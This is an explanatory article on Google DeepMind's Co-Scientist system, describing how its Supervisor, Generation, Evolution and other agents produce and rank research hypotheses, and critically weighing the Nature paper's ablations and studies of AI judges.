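# How Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist divides research work among AI agents and scientists

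## What Co-Scientist is and what the Nature paper reports

Co-Scientist is an artificial intelligence system from Google that proposes research hypotheses. A scientist describes a problem in ordinary language, and the system searches the literature, writes hypotheses, reviews and ranks them, revises the better ones, and returns a ranked list with suggested experiments. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* in May 2026. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, Google Research or Google Cloud, and the others are mainly biologists and clinicians at outside institutions. They present the system as general purpose, though they tested its ideas in the laboratory only in biomedicine.

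A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Given a question, it continues with an answer. Its input, called the prompt, can include instructions and whole research papers as well as the question. An agent is a language model with a role, a set of instructions and access to tools, which are outside programs such as search engines. Co-Scientist's agents use web search most, but they can also search databases such as ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules, and UniProt, which covers proteins. In some collaborations they use AlphaFold, a separate AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins.

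### A run from goal to overview

To illustrate the system, Gottweis and colleagues follow a single example through their methods section. It concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease in which the nerve cells that control movement die. The scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how ALS might arise from changes to the nuclear pore complex, the protein channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. The changes in question are phosphorylations, the attachment of phosphate groups to a protein. (The authors warn that the example may contain errors and that nobody should read it as a suggestion for treatment.)

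The goal can be one sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system uses it to derive a research plan configuration, a structured list of the scientist's preferences, constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. The Supervisor agent then creates a queue of tasks. Early in the run, the Generation agent reads about the subject and writes a first batch of hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews them and discards those with obvious faults.

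The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament. The Ranking agent compares two at a time, often by simulating a debate in which the model argues several sides before choosing a winner. A win raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess, and a loss lowers it. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones, and these also compete in the tournament. The Meta-review agent summarizes recurring faults from the reviews and debates, and the system adds that summary to the other agents' prompts.

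The system repeats these steps many times. In one of the paper's studies, on how genes for antibiotic resistance spread between bacteria, it reached its top-ranked hypothesis in two days. When the Supervisor agent's statistics indicate that the run should stop, the Meta-review agent writes a research overview that groups the best hypotheses into lines of research, with experiments for each. The scientist reads the overview and the ranked list and decides what, if anything, to test in the laboratory.

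People do the laboratory work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), which compares AI systems by whether they carry out experiments, puts Co-Scientist among those that supply hypotheses for others to test. (It also discusses Coscientist, without the hyphen, a different system that links a language model's planning to tools and experiments.) Press accounts differ on whether Co-Scientist also interprets experimental results. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), credits this ability to both Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse whose paper came out on the same day. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) credits it only to Robin, which can evaluate data from certain kinds of biological experiment. Ars Technica's description fits the *Nature* paper better, since Gottweis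 and colleagues list agents that reason directly over public databases and multimodal data as future work, and a link to automated laboratories as a more distant goal. In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues reported later Google work connecting Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor for making thin layered materials, in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026). The system in *Nature* does not include that extension.

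### One model family in seven roles

The system has six specialised agents and a Supervisor agent. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, sorts the six into three phases.

| Agent | What it does | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Decides which specialised agent runs next and how much computation it gets | All |
| Generation | Explores the literature and writes initial hypotheses | Generate |
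| Proximity | Measures how similar the hypotheses are and groups them | Generate |
| Reflection | Reviews hypotheses for correctness, quality and novelty | Debate |
| Ranking | Runs the tournament of pairwise comparisons | Debate |
| Evolution | Writes new hypotheses by refining, combining or simplifying the leaders | Evolve |
| Meta-review | Summarises recurring faults and writes the final overview | Evolve |

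The phases correspond only loosely to what the agents do. For instance, Google DeepMind lists the Proximity agent under generating ideas, but Gottweis and colleagues write that it takes no direct part in generation and mainly helps the Ranking agent arrange matches.

Both accounts describe a team or coalition of agents. In the paper, every agent runs on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. The agents differ in their prompts, the surrounding program logic, and the input each receives. Google did not train separate models for reviewing and inventing. Feedback that passes between agents during a run is added to a prompt as text and does not change the underlying model.

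Sharing a model limits what one agent can catch in another's work. If Gemini has learned a false claim from the literature, the Generation agent may build a hypothesis on it and the Reflection agent may accept it, because both rely on Gemini. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system inherits the weaknesses of its underlying models, including their tendency to state falsehoods. Separate roles could still help, though only tests can show how much. Prompting a model for faults produces different text from prompting it for ideas, and an agent that searches the web can find facts the model lacks.

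The specialised agents are one of the system's four components. Another is the natural-language interface, through which the scientist sets the goal, comments on hypotheses and adds new ones. The third, the asynchronous task framework, runs the queue. Its worker processes take jobs in parallel without waiting for one another, so one hypothesis may be in its fifth match while another has not yet had its first review. The fourth, the context memory, stores the state of the run so that agents can use it in later rounds and a crashed run can restart from it.

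The task framework is designed to let the system use a great deal of test-time compute, which is computation used while a model works on a problem rather than during training. A longer run produces more hypotheses, reviews and matches. According to Google DeepMind, most of a run's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, and far less into generating them. The paper's central technical claim is that hypotheses improve as test-time compute increases.

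### What counts as a good hypothesis

Unless the scientist asks for something else, the system works to five default criteria.

- Alignment with the goal: the output has to match the scientist's stated aims, preferences and constraints.
- Plausibility: the hypothesis should have no readily apparent flaws, and where it contradicts earlier findings it must acknowledge the conflict and justify it.
- Novelty: the hypothesis should go beyond a synthesis of existing work, which the authors regard as a job that "deep research" tools already do.
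- Testability: an experiment must be able to check the hypothesis within the limits that the scientist has set.
- Safety: the output should not enable unsafe, unethical or harmful research.

Scientists can add their own criteria, including the format of the output. Co-Scientist then uses the criteria to judge ideas in reviews and tournament debates, so a badly worded goal can distort the ranking as well as the first batch of ideas.

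Hypotheses that depart further from published work are more novel but harder to support, and some may be new because they are wrong. Co-Scientist's agents can also judge novelty only against the work they can read. Gottweis and colleagues note that the system relies on open-access literature, so it may miss earlier work behind paywalls, and that it has little access to negative results, which often go unpublished. Co-Scientist can therefore treat a hypothesis as new when another laboratory has already tried and dropped it.

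Google DeepMind reports that it commissioned or ran evaluations of misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and then built classifiers to flag unethical research goals.

### What the paper tests

Gottweis and colleagues report several kinds of evidence, the largest set of which comes from Co-Scientist's own tournament. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher Elo ratings on average than those from the beginning. The authors also took 15 harder goals from seven biomedical experts and entered the experts' own best guesses and the output of other AI models into tournaments against Co-Scientist. For 11 of those goals, the experts rated the output of four AI systems without knowing which had produced it. Co-Scientist came out ahead in both comparisons, though the authors call the expert evaluation small. Scientists also chose some of the system's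 hypotheses on leukaemia and liver fibrosis and tested them in the laboratory. In the study of antimicrobial resistance, the researchers had already made their discovery but not yet published it, and Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched what they had found.

Ars Technica observed that both the Google and FutureHouse papers present only biological data, and largely simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". This mostly fits the laboratory work, although the resistance study dealt with a mechanism rather than a drug. The 203 goals included some from mathematics and physics, but the evidence for those consists of Elo ratings, which come from the system's own comparisons.

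None of these tests shows which part of the design is responsible for the results. The paper uses ablations for that, which remove or simplify one component to measure what changes. One ablation compares the Reflection agent with and without web search.

Several ablations use GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Its answers are known, so responses can be checked immediately, unlike a new hypothesis about an unsolved problem. But choosing an answer from a short list is a different task from proposing something new, so a gain on GPQA is indirect evidence about the quality of the system's hypotheses.

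Some of these results are given as an AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a set of scores separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Gottweis and colleagues report AUCs from 0.521 to 0.651 for their reviews. At the top of that range, the right answer scores higher in about 65 out of 100 pairs, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

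Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs most of its authors. This is usual for such systems, but it makes outsiders' ability to check the results more important.

### Publication, model version and code

Gottweis and Natarajan (2025) announced Co-Scientist on 19 February 2025 in *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, and a preprint followed the same month. *Nature* received the manuscript on 20 March 2025, accepted it on 11 May 2026 and published it on 19 May.

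The paper was accepted almost fourteen months after submission. Its agents run on Gemini 2.0, the version in the original announcement. By the time the paper was published, Google had released Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3; *PersonaScienceBench* (2026), a benchmark for scientific agents, cites a technical report on Gemini 3 Flash dated December 2025. The rival systems in the paper's comparisons, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, date from the same period as Gemini 2.0. The scores therefore show how this design performed with early-2025 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

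Gottweis and colleagues argue that the age of the model matters little for the design, because the framework can run on any similar model and should improve as models do. This expectation may well be right, but they report no ablations on a newer model. They also write that they arrived at the design through repeated development and feedback from scientists, and that it reflects what the models of the time could do. A stronger model might need less help from a separate reviewer or might make better use of one, and the ablations on Gemini 2.0 do not show which.

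The authors did not release the source code because, they say, the system is deeply tied to Google's internal infrastructure, running it takes immense computing resources, and unmonitored use of such capable autonomous agents would raise safety concerns. They instead published the prompts, example outputs, and pseudocode (an outline of the program's logic in near-ordinary language) for the agents and the tournament. The public materials also leave out the datasets from the three laboratory applications, though GPQA and the Gemini models are available to anyone.

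The reasons are not equally strong. The cost of computing explains why Google would limit access to a running system, but other researchers could learn from the code without running it at full scale. The safety argument is harder to assess, since the prompts and pseudocode already disclose much of the method. An outside group could use those materials to build something similar and test, for example, whether the tournament improves results enough to justify the computing it uses, but it could not rerun the original system to check the published figures.

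Scientists can apply to use Co-Scientist through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, which Google DeepMind announced on the day the *Nature* paper was published. The announcement does not specify which version of Gemini the tool uses, so it may differ from the system that produced the paper's results.

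## How the Supervisor agent turns a research goal into tasks

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a goal in ordinary prose. Before the agents can work on it, the system has to turn it into the research plan configuration, a more definite statement of what to produce and how to judge it. (Gottweis and colleagues credit this step to the Supervisor agent in a figure caption and to the system as a whole in their methods section.)

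### From the ALS goal to a configuration

In the paper's ALS example, the goal is a novel hypothesis in which phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex causes the disease. Even this short goal contains several instructions, and the table shows one way to separate them. The table illustrates the kinds of information a configuration holds but does not reproduce the published configuration.

| Part of the configuration | Possible entry for the ALS goal |
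|---|---|
| Preference | Propose only new hypotheses |
| Desired attribute | A detailed mechanism, from the phosphorylation to the death of the nerve cells |
| Constraint | The mechanism must involve the nuclear pore complex |
| Evaluation criteria | Novelty, and the feasibility of an experiment to test the idea |

The entry on novelty matters because the Reflection agent filters out known ideas only when the configuration requires it. A published mechanism is no use to someone who wants a new explanation of ALS, but a clinician looking for an existing drug to use against a cancer may prefer a candidate that already has some evidence behind it. In their leukaemia work, Gottweis and colleagues tested some drugs with earlier evidence and ran a separate search for drugs with no preclinical evidence (evidence from before human trials) against the disease. If the system misread the scientist's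 preference, it could discard the candidates the scientist wanted.

Constraints can also limit the number of possible answers. The ALS goal sets no such limit, but in the drug work, the researchers restricted Co-Scientist to a curated list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which allows at most 78,200 drug-cancer pairs.

Biomedical experts wrote the 15 harder goals in the paper's evaluation to a common format, with a title, aims, preferred areas of biology or disease, desirable features of a solution, and limits on experimental techniques. Because this format left the system less to interpret, results on those goals are weak evidence about how it handles a vague request.

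Google has added a step to the public tool that should catch some misreadings. According to Google's *How to research with Hypothesis Generation*, an agent first interviews the user about the research challenge, the areas to explore and any preferences. It then prepares specifications, which the user can check before starting a run. This seems sensible, since a run may take several hours and an error in the specifications would affect all of it.

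### A queue instead of a fixed pipeline

The Supervisor agent uses the configuration to create the task queue. Each task is a piece of work for one agent, such as reviewing a hypothesis or comparing two. A worker process takes the task, sends the appropriate prompt to Gemini, and returns the result to the system.

Google DeepMind calls the Supervisor an "adaptive planner" that breaks a research goal into steps, and Google's *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems* describes it similarly. In the narrower account in *Nature*, the specialised agents already define the kinds of work available, and the Supervisor decides how much of each to do. It does not draw up a research programme that sets, for example, which protein to investigate first in ALS. The Generation agent chooses the initial areas of focus within the subject.

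In a fixed pipeline, every hypothesis in a batch would have to finish one stage before any could enter the next. Suppose four workers each review one hypothesis, and the reviews take 2, 3, 3 and 10 minutes. The three workers that finish early would wait 8, 7 and 7 minutes for the slowest review, wasting 22 of the 40 worker-minutes. With an asynchronous queue, the worker that finishes after 2 minutes can immediately start another job, such as comparing two hypotheses that have already passed review.

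Co-Scientist's tasks probably take different amounts of time, since some reviews involve finding and reading papers, whereas a simple comparison needs only one response from the model. Some tasks must happen in order. The Reflection agent cannot review a hypothesis before it exists, and it gives a full review only to hypotheses that pass a quick initial review. But a delay to one hypothesis need not delay the others.

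This flexibility makes runs harder to repeat exactly, because the order in which jobs finish can affect what later agents read.

### How the Supervisor chooses the next jobs

No single mix of tasks suits a whole run. At the start, the system has few hypotheses and needs more. Later it may have more than it has reviewed, or plenty of reviewed hypotheses that have hardly competed. Gottweis and colleagues describe a loop that adjusts the mix:

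1. The Supervisor periodically calculates statistics on the run. These include the number of hypotheses, the number that still need review, the progress of the tournament, and whether new hypotheses from the Generation agent or refined ones from the Evolution agent are doing better.
2. It writes the statistics to the context memory.
3. It uses them to give each specialised agent a weight.
4. It samples agents according to those weights, and the worker processes carry out the jobs.
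5. It checks the statistics again and either continues or ends the run.

In the simplest form of weighted sampling, an agent's chance of getting the next job is its weight divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. If the Generation agent has a weight of 5 and the weights add up to 10, it has a 50% chance.

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the Proximity and Meta-review agents. Suppose a run has 20 hypotheses, all reviewed, and the tournament has just begun. Each job produces one hypothesis, one review or one match. The Supervisor samples 200 jobs using the first set of weights, recalculates its statistics, and samples another 200 using the second set.

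| Agent | First weight | Chance per job | Expected jobs | Second weight | Chance per job | Expected jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Generation | 5 | 50% | 100 | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| Reflection | 3 | 30% | 60 | 8 | 40% | 80 |
| Ranking | 1 | 10% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 60 |
| Evolution | 1 | 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 40 |

If the first 200 jobs match the expected numbers, the Generation and Evolution agents write 120 hypotheses, but the Reflection agent reviews only 60, leaving 60 waiting. Suppose also that refined hypotheses have won 7 of their 10 appearances in the tournament and the others 13 of 30. The second set of weights therefore moves jobs towards reviews and matches, and favours refinement over new ideas. Over the next 200 jobs, the two agents add 60 hypotheses while the Reflection agent completes 80 reviews, so the backlog falls to 40.

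Because the Supervisor samples, the Generation agent still receives about 20 of those jobs. If the Supervisor always chose the method with the better record, a poor early batch could end the search for new ideas, even if a later batch would have done better.

The Evolution agent, however, starts from hypotheses that have already done well, so its output could win more matches than the Generation agent's even if refinement added very little. Many of the hypotheses it refines also come from the Generation agent. A good record for refined hypotheses may be a reason to do more refinement next, but it does not show that the Evolution agent contributes more to the run.

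The *Nature* article doesn't give values for the weights or a formula for deriving them from the statistics. It also doesn't specify how often the Supervisor recalculates them or exactly how it measures each method's success. The supplement contains the pseudocode for coordinating the agents.

The article also says little about when the system stops. The system uses the statistics to help decide whether the computation has reached a "terminal state", but the article gives no threshold. A system like this could stop when it uses up a computing budget, when it has no reviews left to do, or when its best hypotheses stop gaining in the ratings. The last seems unlikely to explain most of the runs in the paper, because Gottweis and colleagues found no evidence that Elo ratings were levelling off as computation increased. A limit on time or computation is more plausible, though this is an inference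 from the average results.

Users of Google's Hypothesis Generation can partly control the amount of work by choosing a Standard Run for quicker results or an Advanced Run for more extensive analysis. They can have up to three Standard Runs and one Advanced Run in progress at once. Even a long run does not establish that its leading hypothesis is true, because none of the statistics come from a new experiment.

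The Supervisor's adjustment of the weights is reasonable engineering and probably avoids some waste, but its effect on the quality of the hypotheses is unknown. The methods section in *Nature* reports ablations for all six specialised agents but none for the Supervisor. A direct test would give two versions of Co-Scientist the same total computation, one with changing weights and one with a fixed mix of jobs, and compare their hypotheses.

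### What the context memory keeps

A language model does not automatically carry information from one call to the next. If the Reflection agent finds a flaw in an ALS hypothesis, the Evolution agent can address it only if the surrounding program saves the review and includes it in a later prompt. The program stores reviews in the context memory, along with the Supervisor's statistics.

Saved states also let the system restart after a failure. For example, if a component fails after the Reflection agent has reviewed 80 of 100 hypotheses, the system can reload the last saved state and continue from there instead of beginning the run again. The saved state has to include the hypotheses, their reviews and their tournament results, or enough information to recover them. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system saves its state periodically, so it could still lose any work done since the last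 save.

The public tool evidently can't recover from every failure. Google tells users that a run can end with the status "Failed" and that they may be able to get back the credits they spent on it.

The business version keeps a separate record for administrators. Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent* says that each successful run produces one log entry if the organisation has turned on logging. The entry identifies the user and gives the run's start time, duration and token count (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A company could use these entries to charge computing costs to the right department, but not to find out why the Supervisor favoured refinement over new ideas halfway through a run.

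Keeping later work consistent with earlier work is also a problem in long runs. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a research system that analyses data and searches literature for up to 12 hours. According to the paper, earlier agents could take only a limited number of actions before they lost coherence. Kosmos addresses this with a structured "world model", a shared record through which its data analysis and literature search agents exchange information.

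According to the Co-Scientist paper, the system's memory and its repeated improvement of hypotheses together function as an "emergent internal model" of the research process, though not an explicit symbolic one. This is a grand description of a store of saved states. Access to earlier reviews and results would help later agents whether or not the store amounted to a model of research, and the ablations in the methods section do not isolate the memory's contribution.

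### The tools that agents share

The context memory contains what a run has produced so far. Agents use tools to get information from outside the run, through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. For example, an agent might send a search query and receive a list of papers, which the system then adds to the agent's prompt.

In the ALS example, an agent could use web search to look for recent work on the nuclear pore complex that was not in Gemini's training data. The Reflection agent also judges the novelty of ideas much more reliably with search.

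Databases are more useful when the scientist wants answers from a defined set, such as all approved drugs or all known receptors of a certain type. An agent can check a candidate against the records instead of relying on Gemini to recall the whole set. ChEMBL would suit the drug work, while UniProt would be more relevant to ALS because an agent could use it to look up the proteins in the nuclear pore complex.

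Co-Scientist can also index and search a private collection of papers and experimental data that the scientist supplies. This could partly make up for the system's limited access to paywalled papers and negative results. For example, a laboratory could include its own failed experiments. The benefit would depend on how complete and clear the laboratory's records are.

AlphaFold is a more specialised tool whose predicted protein structures can give an agent feedback on a proposed design. Gottweis and colleagues demonstrate this with one qualitative example, which shows that the connection works but not how often it leads to a better hypothesis.

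### What the Supervisor controls and what it does not

The Supervisor allocates computation towards a goal that the scientist has set. If novel ALS hypotheses keep failing review, it can schedule more generation or more refinement. Only the scientist decides whether to drop the novelty requirement or replace ALS with an easier disease, and the paper does not describe the Supervisor as having that authority. The scientist can also refine the goal during a run. The Reflection and Ranking agents, rather than the Supervisor, judge individual hypotheses.

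Even so, the Supervisor's decisions about computation can affect which hypotheses the scientist sees. Suppose the Generation agent writes two equally promising ALS hypotheses, one on the first day and the other shortly before the run ends. The older one has time to receive reviews, win matches and lead to refined versions. The newer one may rank low because it has played few matches, and a scientist who reads only the top few entries would miss it.

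## How hypotheses are generated and refined

Two of Co-Scientist's agents write hypotheses. The Generation agent starts from the scientist's goal and the published literature, while the Evolution agent starts from hypotheses that already rank highly in the tournament. Gottweis and colleagues give each agent a "library of strategies", a collection of prompts for doing the same job in different ways.

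The two agents make up for each other's weaknesses. If all the early ALS hypotheses concern the same pore protein, refining them will mostly produce better hypotheses about that protein, so the Generation agent has to supply different ones. But many of its first drafts will have gaps that a revision could close.

### How the Generation agent finds new ideas

The methods section in *Nature* describes four strategies, as examples rather than a complete list.

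The first method is literature exploration. The agent searches the web, reads the articles it finds, and uses what it learns to search again. It summarises earlier work into a store of facts, then writes a hypothesis that builds on the summary. The published prompt for the writing step tells the model that it is an expert who has finished a literature review. It supplies the goal, the criteria for a strong hypothesis, and the articles together with the agent's reasoning about them. It asks for a description detailed enough for specialists, including the entities involved, the mechanism and the expected outcomes. The agent does not search again during this step, so if it missed an important paper on the nuclear pore complex, the hypothesis can reflect that paper only if Gemini learned about it in training.

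The agent can also simulate a debate among experts. Gemini writes all the parts, and the published prompt sets out how the discussion should go:

1. The opening turn proposes three distinct hypotheses.
2. Later turns ask about anything unclear and criticise the proposals for being impractical or vague.
3. Each of these turns suggests improvements and ends with a refined hypothesis.
4. After three to five turns as a rule, and ten at most, the model writes out the final hypothesis so that it can stand on its own.

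(The Ranking agent also simulates debates, but it uses them to choose between two finished hypotheses.)

Gottweis and colleagues describe Co-Scientist's simulated debates as self-play, a term from game-playing programs that improve by playing against themselves. The comparison is a little generous, because Gemini proposes the idea, raises the objections and decides when they have been answered, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of what the program expected. The debate can catch a fault that Gemini overlooked in its first draft, but probably not a false belief that all the simulated experts share.

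In a third strategy, the agent builds a hypothesis out of assumptions. It looks for intermediate claims that an experiment could test and that would lead to a discovery if true. It breaks these into smaller claims, reasoning from one to the next, and then assembles them into a complete hypothesis. For the ALS goal, the agent might assume that an enzyme attaches extra phosphate groups to a pore protein in motor neurons (the cells that die in ALS), that the extra phosphate changes which molecules get through the pore, and that this change kills the cell.

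Chains like this can look stronger than they are. If each of the three claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 51% chance of being true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With six such claims, the chance falls to 26%. A detailed mechanism, which the ALS goal requires, is therefore less likely to be entirely right than a vague one, but it is more useful to a laboratory because each link can be tested.

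The last strategy, research expansion, works only once a run is under way. The agent reads the existing hypotheses, along with the research overview and feedback from the Meta-review agent, to find directions that the run has not yet explored. If most of the ALS hypotheses so far concern traffic into the nucleus, the agent might look at traffic out of the nucleus.

The agent also summarises and categorises each hypothesis so that a scientist can find the main idea without reading a full proposal. Gottweis and colleagues include the agent's answer to the ALS goal among their examples. This answer, which domain experts reviewed, is a useful illustration of the format, but expert review can't establish that the mechanism occurs in patients.

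### How the Evolution agent revises the leaders

The methods section lists six strategies for working from the leading hypotheses.

| Strategy | What the Evolution agent does |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Finds weak points, searches for and reads relevant articles, and fills gaps in the reasoning |
| Coherence and feasibility | Repairs inconsistencies and faulty starting assumptions, and makes the proposal more practical |
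| Inspiration | Writes a new hypothesis suggested by one or more of the leaders |
| Combination | Joins the best parts of several leaders |
| Simplification | Reduces a hypothesis to something easier to test |
| Divergent thinking | Moves away from a chosen group of hypotheses and writes something different |

An invented example shows how grounding and simplification might work. It is an illustration, not output from Co-Scientist. Suppose this hypothesis ranks near the top of the ALS run:

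*In motor neurons under stress, an enzyme attaches extra phosphate groups to Nup62, a protein in the nuclear pore. The pore then admits less TDP-43, a protein that normally works inside the nucleus. TDP-43 builds up outside the nucleus, and the cell dies.*

To ground the hypothesis, the agent first looks for weaknesses. One is that the hypothesis doesn't identify the enzyme, so the agent searches for enzymes that act on pore proteins and are unusually active in ALS. Suppose it finds a paper about a candidate, here called kinase K (a kinase is an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups). The new version names kinase K and predicts that a drug blocking it will return TDP-43 to the nucleus, which gives a laboratory a specific experiment to run. But the new version also depends on the paper's claim about kinase K. If that claim is wrong, the new version fails even if the original idea was right.

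The agent might then simplify the grounded version by dropping the last step:

*Kinase K slows the entry of TDP-43 into the nucleus by attaching phosphate groups to Nup62.*

Researchers could test this in cultured cells by altering Nup62 so that kinase K can't attach phosphate groups to it, and then seeing where TDP-43 collects. This simplified version is easier to test but less aligned with the scientist's goal of finding a cause of ALS, because a positive result would no longer show that the process kills motor neurons. The Ranking agent has to weigh that tradeoff using the scientist's criteria when it compares the versions.

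The Evolution agent's divergent thinking hardly counts as revision. Like the Generation agent's research expansion, it is meant to produce ideas unlike those the run already has. The two agents' roles also overlap because the Generation agent's literature prompt can include an existing hypothesis.

### Why a revision never overwrites its parent

After the two revisions, the pool holds all three versions of the invented hypothesis. The Evolution agent adds new hypotheses and never edits or deletes the ones it works from. Gottweis and colleagues chose this rule to protect the leading hypotheses from bad revisions.

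Co-Scientist keeps the original hypothesis when it adds a revision. The grounded version enters the tournament with the same starting rating as any new hypothesis, while the original keeps the rating it has earned. The revision moves above the original only if it wins enough matches. Overwriting the original would mean accepting each revision as soon as it was written. If the paper on kinase K then turned out to be irrelevant, the better version would be gone, and later revisions would build on the mistake.

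The rule also lets the agent try riskier changes. Most attempts at divergent thinking may fail, but a failed attempt wastes only the computation used to write and judge it. If a simplification goes too far, the agent can return to the fuller version and revise it differently.

How well this works depends on how the hypotheses are judged. If the Ranking agent tends to score versions with more detail and references higher, a grounded revision could overtake its parent without being more likely to be true. The parent would stay in the pool, but with a lower rank.

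The pool of hypotheses keeps growing because revisions join it without replacing their parents. If a run starts with 20 hypotheses and the Evolution agent adds 10 in each of 8 rounds, the pool reaches 100, less whatever the Reflection agent discards. A pool of *n* hypotheses has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from 20 to 100 raises the number of possible matches from 190 to 4,950, about 26 times as many. Co-Scientist saves work by prioritizing some matches, but every new hypothesis still needs at least an initial review and some matches before its rating is informative.

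A strong hypothesis and its revisions could also fill the top of the list with variations on a single idea. The system can use the Proximity agent's groupings to remove duplicates.

### What the ablations measured

Gottweis and colleagues report that a diverse set of the Generation agent's strategies contributed correct hypotheses across different benchmarks, but the article gives no figure for this. The finding doesn't show how much is gained by using several strategies, because they may succeed on the same questions. Two strategies that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly would together cover 80 questions if they had 40 correct answers in common, but only 60 if they succeeded on the same ones.

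However, two runs of the same strategy would also differ, because a language model's answers vary between runs. The fairest comparison would be between two strategies used once each and one strategy used twice. A correct answer among the candidates is also of little use unless the system can identify it. The result suggests that using several strategies is sensible, but it doesn't establish that every strategy is worth having.

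Refinement by the Evolution agent raised precision on GPQA, the multiple-choice science benchmark, from 70.9% to 75.4%. Precision here is presumably the share of the system's proposed answers that are correct. The paper's data statement lists GPQA's "diamond" set, which has 198 questions, so a gain of 4.5 percentage points on that set would be about nine more correct answers. The paper doesn't give a margin of error for the gain or report whether using the same computation to write new answers would have helped as much.

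Still, GPQA has an answer key, so the gain can't come merely from Gemini rating its own revisions higher. The gain is reasonable evidence that refinement corrects mistakes in scientific reasoning, and research hypotheses can contain the same kinds of mistakes. GPQA is a much poorer test of originality, because it penalizes departures from the expected answer, which a scientist may want in research. It therefore can't show whether divergent thinking is useful, and it provides little evidence about combining two promising ideas.

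The other measure, the quality of research hypotheses, is closer to Co-Scientist's real work. Refinement raised the average quality score from 4.7 to 5.6 on a dataset Gottweis and colleagues built. An automatic evaluation produced the scores, so the value of this result depends on how well such evaluations match scientists' judgement.

Later research on AI judges has had mixed results. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts and several language models scored 50 research proposals from nine systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. The three best AI judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, which the paper treats as comparable to the agreement between the experts.

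The comparison makes the AI judges look slightly better than they are, because averaging the two experts' scores cancels out some of each expert's quirks and makes the average easier to agree with than one person's scores. If a third expert agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other, the third expert's expected correlation with their average would be 0.56/√0.78, or about 0.63. By these figures, the best AI judges come fairly close to matching another expert but fall slightly short.

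Other results are less favourable to AI judges. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) reports that an AI judge's ratings of idea quality had a correlation of only 0.307 with the average human rating, compared with 0.501 between humans. On two measures of novelty, however, the AI judge agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), no model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with scientists' judgements on any dimension, and the AI judges tended to give nearly everything the same middling rating.

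*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) suggests that AI judges can overrate the novelty of research questions written by models. The judges in the study consistently gave these questions high novelty scores. Experts who compared 50 samples without knowing where they came from disagreed strongly with the AI judges about which questions were non-obvious. The experts noted that many of the generated questions were phrased like research gaps but were not very original.

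Automatic scores are a particular worry for the Evolution agent because several of its strategies make a hypothesis read better. Grounding adds supporting literature, and the coherence strategy tidies the argument. These changes may also improve the science, but the score could rise even if they improved only the presentation. The increase from 4.7 to 5.6 is therefore some evidence that the hypotheses got better, but weak evidence that they became more original. A blinded comparison, in which experts saw each revision beside the hypothesis it was based on, would be more convincing.

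GPQA precision and average quality do not measure variety, so both could rise while the hypotheses became more alike. Gottweis and colleagues list the homogenisation of research as a risk of such systems. Tang and Yang (2026) tested for this in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* by comparing their own version of Co-Scientist's tournament design with three other agent designs and a single prompt. Each received sets of five related papers and had to propose new research. Across five language models, the experiment produced 219,655 ideas in 12 fields.

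Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between the lists. A larger distance means two ideas are less alike.

| Average distance | Single prompt | Co-Scientist version | Human papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Between ideas in the same research area | 0.546 | 0.563 | 0.599 |
| From the five starting papers | 0.265 | 0.328 | 0.410 |

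In the first row, the human papers are the starting papers themselves. In the second, they are later papers that cite at least one starting paper. The Co-Scientist version produced more varied ideas than the single prompt and moved further from the starting papers, but it fell short of human researchers on both measures. The Evolution agent does not account for all of the improvement over the single prompt, which was the only design without literature search. Tang and Yang attribute the greater distance from the starting papers to search.

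They also found that only 10.5% of the ideas from all the designs contained a research question that wasn't in the starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. The scarcity of new questions may matter less for Co-Scientist than for a system meant to choose its own problems, because the scientist provides the question.

These figures may not apply directly to Google's system, because Tang and Yang used a reconstruction and four of their five models were fairly small. Distance also doesn't measure merit, since a foolish idea can be far from the existing literature. But the study gives reason to doubt that prompting for novelty is enough to produce it. Every design it tested included instructions to be original, and the ideas still clustered more closely than the human papers did.

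## How hypotheses are reviewed

Reviewing a hypothesis means judging it against the scientist's criteria and the available evidence, while ranking means comparing two hypotheses and picking the better one. Co-Scientist needs both because ranking always produces a winner, even when every hypothesis in the run is wrong, whereas all of them can be rejected in review.

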